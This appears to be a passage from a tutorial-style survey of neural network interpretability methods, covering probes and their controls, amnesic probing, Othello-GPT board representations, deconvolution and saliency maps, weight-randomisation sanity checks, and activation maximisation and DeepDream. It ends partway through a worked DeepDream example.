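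Recent work has designed controls to account for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

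*Fresh in memory* (2025) applies the same idea to probes that detect how recently a model learned something. Such a probe might only be detecting larger activations, or greater confidence about recent material. To control for this, the paper trains probes on examples balanced for these differences.

### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Even if the probe has found something the network encodes, the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained one version only on past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help it decide, and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

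They then probed both for tense, using sentences in the present and the past. Chance accuracy was 50%. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate on the version trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate on the other. The probe's training and test sentences had different main verbs, so it could not have succeeded by memorising verbs.

Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with, which had been learned from a large body of other text. When the researchers trained the ordinary network with random starting values instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But it remained above chance even in networks that started with random values and were trained only on the past tense.

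In a simpler experiment, the network compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks encoded less of this information, which suggests that networks sometimes keep information because they have spare capacity.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. They removed a property from the activations and measured the effect on the network's main task. Suppose a linear probe detects the property using a list of weights $w$. They subtract the part of the activations $h$ that lies in the direction of $w$:

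$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot h'=0$, so that probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still detect it along a different direction, so they fit a new one and repeat the process until linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Removing directions does damage no matter what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. They worked on the final representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context and represents each word with 768 numbers. The table shows how accurately BERT predicted words before and after each removal.

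| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words: before | Words: property removed | Words: random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that the network uses this property, because removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter as well, but this result is harder to interpret because they removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful.

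Information about where phrases start was easy to decode, but removing it did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may only mean that BERT had finished using the information in an earlier layer. BERT could also see the words it was predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the information about phrase starts reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.5%.

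Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original procedure and found the same overall pattern, though the numbers differed. It recommends two newer removal methods that should remove less unrelated information.

### The Othello experiments

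In some cases, researchers can also change the property to a chosen value. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board.

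Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move from a vocabulary of 60 squares, without giving it the board or the rules. After 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another version, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have succeeded by memorising whole games.

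They fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so training had made the board easier to decode. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself when the model does not.

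The intervention gives a better answer. Li and colleagues chose a disc and calculated how to alter the model's activations so that the probe would report the opposite colour:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $B'$ is the board with the disc flipped, $L$ is the probe's error measured against that board and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The weights of the model and the probe stay fixed. Later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit in each later layer.

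If the model uses this representation, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. The researchers tested this on 1,000 positions. For a board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game.

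In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that a linear probe could recover the board state when trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both its ownership and whose turn it is. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and black's turn is +1 and white's is −1, then the product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can add these numbers but cannot multiply them, so it can read ownership from a layer and still fail to read colour. Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict colour rather than ownership.

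The new probe also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's own direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x+\alpha\,p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the chosen direction. Flipping a disc in this way left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, which reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02. It is hard to explain these results by saying that the probe computed the board, because adding a single direction changed the model's moves in the way the probe's labels predicted.

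The model's board representation does not account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also have a simpler method for late positions, where most of the empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model appears to use more than one method.

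*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how much of the probes' accuracy requires knowledge of the flips. Someone who knew only where each player had placed discs could predict much of the board. The linear probe for black and white was 74.5% accurate, which is no better than this baseline. The linear probe for ownership was 98.6% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers have found linear board representations even in single-layer models, and stronger ones in deeper models.

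### Do probes work on new kinds of data?

Othello has exact rules, so researchers can generate as many correctly labelled positions as they need. In ordinary language, a probe may learn a feature specific to the dataset it was fitted on, and held-out examples from the same dataset will not reveal the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations.

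A probe's success on new data can also be ambiguous. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) fitted probes to tell whether a language model considered a word likely or unlikely, using text that made no factual claims, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes that read a summary of how a layer transforms its input transferred better than probes that read the activations directly. The paper takes this as evidence that the summary captures how the model produces true statements. But true statements are often more plausible than false ones, so the probes might have transferred by detecting plausibility.

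*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tests whether a probe can predict how well a model will generalise after further training. The researchers first measured how accurately a linear probe could read 70 kinds of factual relation from 11 language models. They then trained the models on new facts that followed the pattern of a relation the models already knew, and tested them on subjects left out of the training. The models generalised better on relations that the probe had read more accurately beforehand.

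In one example, the probe had picked the wrong answer for "snail", and the model later made the corresponding mistake. This links the probe's output to the model's behaviour more closely than accuracy on held-out data does, but it is still a correlation. To show that the linear encoding causes the generalisation, researchers would have to change the encoding before the further training and see whether the models generalised differently.

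## What does deconvolution show?

Deconvolution traces one unit's activation back to the pixels of a particular photograph. The researcher then looks at the result and judges what the unit responded to. This needs no labels, whereas a probe can only find properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. For example, nobody will fit a ruler probe unless they suspect that rulers matter.

Researchers could already display each first-layer filter of a convolutional network as a small picture, because each of its weights multiplies one pixel value. Filters in later layers combine the outputs of many earlier channels, so their weights do not form a picture. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what these later filters responded to. They trained an eight-layer network, whose first five layers were convolutional, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

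### From one activation back to the pixels

Suppose a channel in the second convolutional layer of the invented skin classifier responds strongly at one position in the photograph with the ruler. The researcher runs the photograph through the network, keeps that one activation and sets all the others in the layer to zero. The deconvnet then reverses the operations of each layer in turn, down to the pixels.

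Max pooling cannot be reversed exactly, because it discards three of the four numbers in each block. The deconvnet approximates the reversal by recording, on the way up, which position in each block held the largest number. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. In the earlier example, a block containing 0, 2.3, 0.4 and 1.1 became 2.3, so the switch points to the second position. If the value coming back down is 1.5, the unpooling step puts it there and puts 0 in the other three positions.

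Next, the deconvnet rectifies the result with a ReLU, because the activations it is trying to reconstruct were never negative.

The last step applies the filter in reverse. In the forward pass, a first-layer neuron turns 25 pixel values into one number. To go back, the deconvnet multiplies the returning value by each of the neuron's 25 weights and adds the products to the 25 positions the neuron took its input from, summing the contributions where patches overlap. This is the transposed filter, which in practice is the original filter flipped vertically and horizontally. The deconvnet repeats unpooling, rectifying and filtering until it reaches the pixels.

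Because the switches come from the photograph, the same unit produces a different picture for each photograph. Each picture looks like a small piece of the original, with some structures strengthened and others missing. A single picture therefore does not show what the unit responds to in general.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, showed how much the pictures depend on the switches. Their network shrinks its channels by moving some filters two positions at a time instead of by max pooling. It therefore has no switches, and a deconvnet can run on it without any photograph. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but no recognisable structure for the higher ones. They suggest that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a unit in a high layer responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so no single picture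 can represent them all.

### What Zeiler and Fergus found

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected channels in layers 2 to 5 and found the nine ImageNet validation photographs that activated each channel most. They projected each of the nine activations separately and printed the resulting pictures beside the corresponding patches of the photographs.

The channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. Layer 4 channels were more specific to particular classes, and responded to features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 had channels for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses. Zeiler and Fergus also projected activations at intervals during training. The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training photographs, but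 those for the upper layers took 40 to 50 passes.

The nine photo patches for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, and anyone trying to name the channel from them would have looked for a resemblance between the foreground objects. The projections largely left out these objects but kept the grass behind them, which a researcher with only the patches could easily have overlooked.

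This is evidence that the channel prefers grass, but the nine photographs are only the ones that activate it most strongly out of 50,000, and it may respond to other things at more ordinary levels. The pictures also do not show whether the network uses the grass to name the object standing on it.

### Covering parts of the photograph

To test which parts of a photograph the network used to classify it, Zeiler and Fergus covered one part with a grey square, ran the photograph through the network again and recorded the probability of the correct class. They repeated this with the square at positions all over the image. At each position, they also recorded the total activation of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

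In one of the three printed examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduced the channel's activation and sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball".

In the other two examples, the strongest channel responded to one part of the image and the classification depended mostly on another. In a photograph of a car, the channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the channel responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog. So even the most active channel in the last convolutional layer can respond to something that has little influence on the classification, and a deconvnet picture of that channel would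 mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of the classification.

The test also directly supported the projections. When the square covered the region shown in a channel's projection, the channel's activation dropped, so the projection had correctly identified the part of the image that excited the channel. Three examples are too few, though, to tell how often this holds.

In a related experiment with five photographs of dogs, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in each and compared how the activations changed. At layer 5, covering an eye or the nose changed the activations more consistently across the dogs than covering random parts did. By layer 7, most of this difference had disappeared. The network had apparently learned some correspondence between the same parts of different faces, although nobody had labelled eyes or noses.

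Covering part of a photograph with a grey square has its own weakness, because the square adds new edges. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues found in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that the colour of the square affected which regions seemed important. To reduce the risk of adding a feature that the network recognises, their software can instead fill the square with random pixel values, a method they took from earlier work.

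### Did the pictures lead to a better network?

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to look for faults in an existing design. They rebuilt the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer filters contained very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The pictures for its second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning its filters moved four pixels at a time.

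They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The pictures became cleaner, and the top-5 error on the validation set was 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their replication of the original design. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked answers.

The comparison does not isolate how much the pictures contributed to the improvement. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, where the original design had split the channels between two graphics processors, and its training procedure rescaled any filter whose weights grew too large. Zeiler and Fergus give one error rate for all these changes together. They also found that adding more channels to layers 3 to 5, which no picture had suggested, reduced the error further, to 16.0%.

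Even if the smaller filters and stride account for most of the gain, someone might have found them by trial and error. We can conclude only that the pictures pointed to a plausible fault and that the redesigned network did better.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Shortly after the deconvnet appeared, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed the saliency map. (The same paper also generated images of whole classes, which belong with activation maximisation.) They took the logit $S_c$ for a class $c$ and approximated it, for images very close to a given photograph $I_0$, by a weighted sum of the pixels:

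$$S_c(I)\approx w\cdot I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient that the map displays. Each pixel in a colour photograph has three weights, and the map shows their largest absolute value.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether these maps could locate objects. They marked the most salient 5% of pixels as object and the least salient 30% as background, then used colour to extend the two regions over the rest of the photograph. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The network had never been trained on the positions of objects, so this is a respectable result, and it shows that the gradient contains information about location.

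They also showed that a deconvnet performs almost the same calculation as backpropagating a gradient. Both methods pass a signal backwards through each filter using its transpose, and through max pooling to the position of the maximum, which the deconvnet records in a switch. The two methods differ only at the ReLU.

Let $x$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up and $r$ the signal that reaches it on the way down. For a saliency map, $r$ says how fast the chosen logit would rise if the ReLU's output rose. The saliency map passes the signal on if $x$ was positive. The deconvnet ignores $x$ and passes the signal on if $r$ is positive. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, which passes the signal on only if both numbers are positive:

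$$r_{\text{saliency}}=r\,[x>0],\qquad r_{\text{deconvnet}}=r\,[r>0],\qquad r_{\text{guided}}=r\,[x>0]\,[r>0]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Here is what happens to four neurons:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Saliency map | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
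| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron 1 was active, and more activity there would lower the logit. The saliency map keeps this negative signal, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation delete it as they work back towards the input. In the skin classifier, neuron 1 might respond to the smooth, even colouring of a harmless mole, so these two methods would remove evidence against melanoma.

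The ReLU turned neuron 2's input of −1 into 0, so the neuron was off. A slight change in that input would leave the output at 0 and the logit unchanged, so the saliency map blocks the signal there. The deconvnet still passes on the full 4.

Of the three methods, only the saliency map gives a true gradient, so the numbers from the other two do not measure how the logit would change if the pixels changed.

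Springenberg and colleagues needed guided backpropagation because the deconvnet had failed on the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling. Guided backpropagation uses the record of which neurons were active in place of the missing switches. It also produced sharper pictures than the deconvnet on a standard network trained with pooling. But the comparison was based mainly on sharpness, and a sharp picture of the photograph may not accurately show what the network did with it.

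### Recovering the photograph from a random network

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested all three methods on VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with a photograph of a tabby cat. They ran each method from the logit of the predicted class, then from the logits of randomly chosen classes. The saliency map changed greatly with the class, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave clear pictures of the cat that hardly changed.

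They then repeated the comparison on 10,000 photographs, measuring the distance between the pictures for two random classes. The distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the other two methods. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a good deal, while the pictures from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

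Nie and colleagues' explanation is that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input. They proved this for a network with random weights, one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of logits. A patch of two pixels is enough to show the idea behind the proof.

Let the patch be $(1,0)$, and suppose the network has four filters: $(1,2)$, $(1,-2)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$. Multiplying each by the patch and adding gives 1, 1, −1 and −1, so only the first two filters are active after the ReLU. Guided backpropagation keeps only active filters with a positive signal from above. If both signals are 1, the average of the two filters is

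$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1,2)+(1,-2)\big]=(1,0)$$

which is the patch. The filters were active because they pointed roughly in the patch's direction, and in every other direction they cancelled out.

The same thing happens with a large number of random filters. If the weights of a filter $w$ are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then for any patch $y$ the average contribution is

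$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert y\rVert$ is the length of $y$ as a vector. Every patch comes back as a copy of itself, and together the patches form the photograph. The chosen class drops out because the positive weights leading to one random logit have the same average as those leading to any other.

The result is approximate. It requires many filters and assumes that all patches have the same length. Fewer filters are needed when they are small. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

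The two-pixel example also shows why the other methods behave differently in this network. A saliency map keeps negative signals, so if the signals to the two active filters are 1 and −1, it gives $(1,2)-(1,-2)=(0,4)$, which is unrelated to the patch. A deconvnet without pooling includes the inactive filters too, and when the signals are equal, all four filters sum to $(0,0)$. Nie and colleagues also proved that both methods produce noise when the signals are random.

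Max pooling changes this for the deconvnet. Pooling selects the largest number in a block, and that number usually comes from an active neuron. The switches therefore send the signal back mostly through active neurons, a condition that guided backpropagation imposes directly. The match is imperfect because a block may contain only zeros, or several active neurons of which pooling keeps one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may explain the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

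Their experiments agreed with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. With max pooling added, the deconvnet did too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail, although the network had learned nothing.

### What training adds

The proof does not cover trained networks, whose filters are no longer random. In the trained VGG-16, guided backpropagation left out much of the background and kept the cat, so training does affect the picture. Nie and colleagues describe this as partial recovery, in which the trained filters let some patches through, especially those with edges, and block others.

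To see which layers were responsible, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared. Loading the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. Those layers turn the representation into scores for the 1,000 classes, so a picture that looks the same when they are random cannot explain why one class scored highest.

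Nie and colleagues also suggest that this happens because the neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 seem to have very similar weight distributions, so each would send back nearly the same picture. Their evidence for this is weaker, since they show the weights of only two randomly chosen neurons.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) gives a more general account, covering a range of methods that replace the gradient with some other backward signal. It found that in most of them the combined effect of many backward steps converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting signal into the same pattern, varying only in strength and sign, so it makes little difference whether the signal starts from "cat" or from "busby". The paper found that negative signals are crucial for avoiding this, and the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both delete them.

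### The weight-randomisation tests

If a picture explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting with the logits and working down through 17 blocks of layers to the pixels. After each replacement, they compared the new saliency map with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

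Randomising the network's weights substantially changed the plain gradient but not guided backpropagation, even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to those from guided backpropagation.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the other, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph before multiplying. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs in these maps, the pixels ranked in a similar order before and after randomisation. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because both methods multiply the gradient by the photograph.

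Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the wrong answers for over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

They did not test the deconvnet, but *When Explanations Lie* did, and the deconvnet failed along with guided backpropagation and several other methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that all methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to it. It also questioned what that sensitivity means, since random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier.

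### Are the tests fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images decided the outcome of the sanity checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it. A map of a random network may well do the same, so the similarity between the two maps is weak evidence about the method.

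They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same group of five classes, which included espresso but not baboon. For a network trained on this task, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, or one trained on ordinary ImageNet, it highlighted both. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some handwritten digits. The maps highlighted the shape for a network trained to recognise shapes, and the digit for one trained to recognise digits.

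Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists largely of example pictures, but it refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what the network has learned. It is compatible with Nie and colleagues' account, in which trained filters block the parts of an image that the task does not need. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, rather than one network's pictures for two competing classes, which is where guided backpropagation had failed.

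Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the tests measure similarity. One common measure, SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch, and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each map varies within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far they vary together and $C$ is a constant. If a method simply returns random noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero and the similarity is very low. The method then passes the test easily while explaining nothing. Gradients in ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so part of their success may come from this.

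They also point out that some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct. If the lower layers do not respond to a stretch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so an accurate map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, which has shortcuts that carry activations past some layers, randomising a single layer left the logits correlated with the originals, so an accurate explanation should not change very much.

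Both points are reasons not to use the tests to rank methods, but they are weaker as a defence of guided backpropagation. The argument about lower layers applies only while those layers keep their learned weights, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the same pictures after they randomised all the weights.

Binder and colleagues' own comparison is harder to dismiss. They blurred regions of photographs and checked how well each method had predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation both did substantially better than the plain gradient. Several of these researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which had failed the randomisation test in *When Explanations Lie*.

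This result is consistent with the finding that the pictures barely change with the class. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering it usually lowers the score of the correct class. A map that highlights the object will predict this drop well, even if the map is the same for every other class. A better test would use photographs containing objects from two classes and check whether the map for each class predicts the effect of covering that class's object.

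### Where a unit responds, and why a class wins

Deconvolution can still show which part of a photograph a unit in the middle of a network responded to. This is partly because of the wiring, since a neuron receives signals from only a limited patch of the image and the projection cannot extend beyond it. Zeiler and Fergus's covering test supports the rest. The fine detail inside the patch is less reliable, because the method tends to restore edges whether or not the unit depends on them. Adebayo and colleagues also cite Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that some of these backward methods distinguish poorly between neurons. Before naming a unit from its pictures, it is therefore worth projecting a few other units from the same position to see whether their pictures look different.

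A deconvnet picture does not explain why the network chose a class. Suppose the picture for the malignant logit of the skin classifier shows a mole and a sharp, bright ruler. The picture for the benign logit would probably show the ruler too, because it has strong edges. A saliency map would at least differ between the classes when there are more than two, but it describes the effect of very small changes in brightness, and removing a ruler is a large change. Showing that the ruler decided the diagnosis requires an intervention like the one Winkler and colleagues made with scale bars.

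## How does DeepDream work, and what do its images show?

Deconvolution works backwards from an activation, whereas DeepDream changes the image itself. It grew out of activation maximisation.

### Searching for the image a unit prefers

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation as an alternative to collecting the training images that excite a unit most. Their search has one constraint:

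$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, and $\rho$ is a fixed limit on the image's length as a vector. The limit is necessary because a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, and doubling every pixel value would double the sum. With the limit in place, the best image for a first-layer unit is

$$x^{*}=\rho\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

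which is the unit's own filter, rescaled. In the first layer, the method therefore returns the picture of the filter that researchers could already print.

Higher layers have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and used gradient ascent to increase the activation. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

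Gradient ascent of this kind can stop at a local maximum, so a different starting image might lead to a different result. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network and found that it mostly activated that unit rather than its neighbours. Some third-layer patterns looked a little like digits, and others were corners.

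With larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the climb no longer converged on a single pattern. A larger synthesised image may therefore be only one of several that strongly excite the unit.

### Images of a whole class

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the logits of an ImageNet classifier. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty on large pixel values:

$$I^{*}=\arg\max_I\; S_c(I)-\lambda\lVert I\rVert^2$$

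$S_c(I)$ is the logit for class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step of the climb is then

$$I\leftarrow I+\eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}-2\lambda I\right)$$

The gradient pushes each pixel in the direction that raises the logit, and the penalty pulls it back towards zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the gradient for some pixel stays at 0.6, the push and the pull cancel when the pixel reaches 3. A pixel can stay far from zero only if this raises the logit enough to offset the penalty.

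Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from every photograph before training, so zero here means that average image. They started the optimisation from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end.

The finished images combined several aspects of a class's appearance, because the process can add any feature that raises the class's logit, whether or not a real photograph would contain them all. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) compares generated images to the superstimuli of animal research, which are simplified objects that provoke a stronger reaction than real ones.

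Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the probability because a class can become more probable without any more evidence for it. In the earlier skin example, logits of 1.0 for benign and 3.0 for malignant gave a probability of 0.88 for malignant. Raising the malignant logit to 5.0 increases this to 0.98, and so does lowering the benign logit to −1.0. An image that maximised the probability might therefore contain fewer signs of a harmless mole and no more signs of melanoma. A network with 1,000 classes has 999 other logits that could be lowered. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising the probability and got less distinct images.

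*Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to these methods, also reports better pictures from logits, but suggests that the softmax may simply be harder to climb. The probability $P_c$ rises with its own logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_c}=P_c(1-P_c)$$

If the network gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 for an untouched image, this rate is only about 0.001, so the gradient starts out very weak. The guide also describes trying a reformulation that is usually easier to optimise, but it did not seem to improve the pictures. This is some evidence against the second explanation, but no proper experiment has isolated either one.

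### The DeepDream algorithm

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, chose a whole layer instead of one unit or class. DeepDream increases the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations $a_i$:

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$$

They released the code two weeks later with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). The notebook containing it, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. With its default settings and a photograph of the sky 1,024 pixels wide, the procedure is:

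1. Make three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the last. The four versions are 1,024, 731, 522 and 373 pixels wide. Begin with the smallest.
2. Shift the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. Pixels pushed off one edge return at the opposite edge.
3. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and compute the gradient of $L$ for every pixel.
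4. Rescale the gradient so that the average change is 1.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Add it to the image and undo the shift.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, take everything that the procedure has added to the photograph, enlarge it and add it to the next larger copy. Continue until the full-size version is finished.

This makes 40 changes in all. The sizes matter because a neuron in a given layer always takes its input from a patch with the same number of pixels. In the smallest copy, that patch covers a larger part of the scene, so the patterns added there become big shapes in the final picture. Later rounds add finer detail. TensorFlow's tutorial *DeepDream* first runs the procedure at a single size and gets a noisy picture whose patterns all seem to have the same scale.

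Randomly shifting the image between steps makes some patterns of fine noise less likely to build up, because those patterns excite a layer only when they line up exactly with its filters. The shift therefore acts as a weak image prior, a constraint that keeps the picture closer to natural images.

The notebook also enlarges the finished picture by about 5%, feeds it back in, and repeats this 100 times. After enough repetitions, the original sky no longer matters, and random noise would work equally well as a starting point. Some patterns appear more often than others, but a user can vary them by supplying a second photograph as a guide. The procedure then matches the activations more closely to the most similar ones from the guide, so a picture of flowers can change the style of the result without retraining.

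### Why DeepDream amplifies what is already there

An example with two channels illustrates the effect of squaring the activations. Suppose their filters, $u$ and $v$, each have length 1 and are perpendicular, so adding one filter's pattern to the image doesn't change the other channel's activation. For the starting image $x$, the activations are $u\cdot x=3$ and $v\cdot x=1$.

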